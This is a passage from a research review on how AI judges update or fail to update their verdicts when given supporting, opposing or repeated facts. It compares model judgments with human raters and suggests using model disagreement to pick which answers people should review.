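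Sadhu and colleagues' study comes closer to the one-fact design. After each new fact, models said whether the conclusion still followed and whether the fact had strengthened or weakened it. They often judged the fact's effect correctly but got the conclusion wrong. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95.4% of the opposing facts as weakening, but it gave the right answer about the conclusion only 20.3% of the time. A person might do this out of stubbornness, but in a model it may have more to do with the format, since reversing the order of the two questions made most of the models tested worse at both. How stubborn a model looks can also depend on a setting. When Qwen3-32B reasoned at length before answering, the gap between its accuracy on supporting and opposing facts fell from 67 percentage points to about one.

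Repetition can also mislead AI judges. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) gave models several documents that contradicted their initial answer. DeepSeek-R1-8B flipped in 67.6% of cases when the documents contained different evidence and in 76.5% when they were paraphrases of a single document. Researchers who showed an AI judge several paraphrases of one omitted fact would probably overestimate that fact's effect.

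Direct comparisons between AI judges and people are rare. Malaviya and colleagues supplied details about users, which swayed AI judges more than human raters. Zhang and Wu had a person judge some of the same explanations as an AI verifier, without knowing its verdicts. The person also found the answer unsupported in 19 of 20 cases where an error had led the verifier to withdraw its support. The person rejected the explanation or called it unclear in nine of ten cases where the verifier had accepted it despite the error. Although the researchers chose these cases to be revealing, the results suggest that an AI judge's flips may be more trustworthy than its failures to flip.

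AI judges could still help researchers decide which answers to pay people to judge. In the Meta study, the best predictor of which verdicts would flip was how much the nine models disagreed before anyone challenged them (an average correlation of 0.59). Researchers could have a group of models judge thousands of answers, then have people judge mainly the disputed ones, along with a random sample of the rest to catch facts that all the models had missed.

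Most of these tests used older models, and newer ones may revise their conclusions more sensibly. Neither *Jagged Judges* nor *DERELAB* gave people the same tests, so we don't know which model, if any, changes its verdict when people would. To find out, researchers could run the protocol on people and several AI judges, using the same few hundred answers and facts, and compare which verdicts flip.
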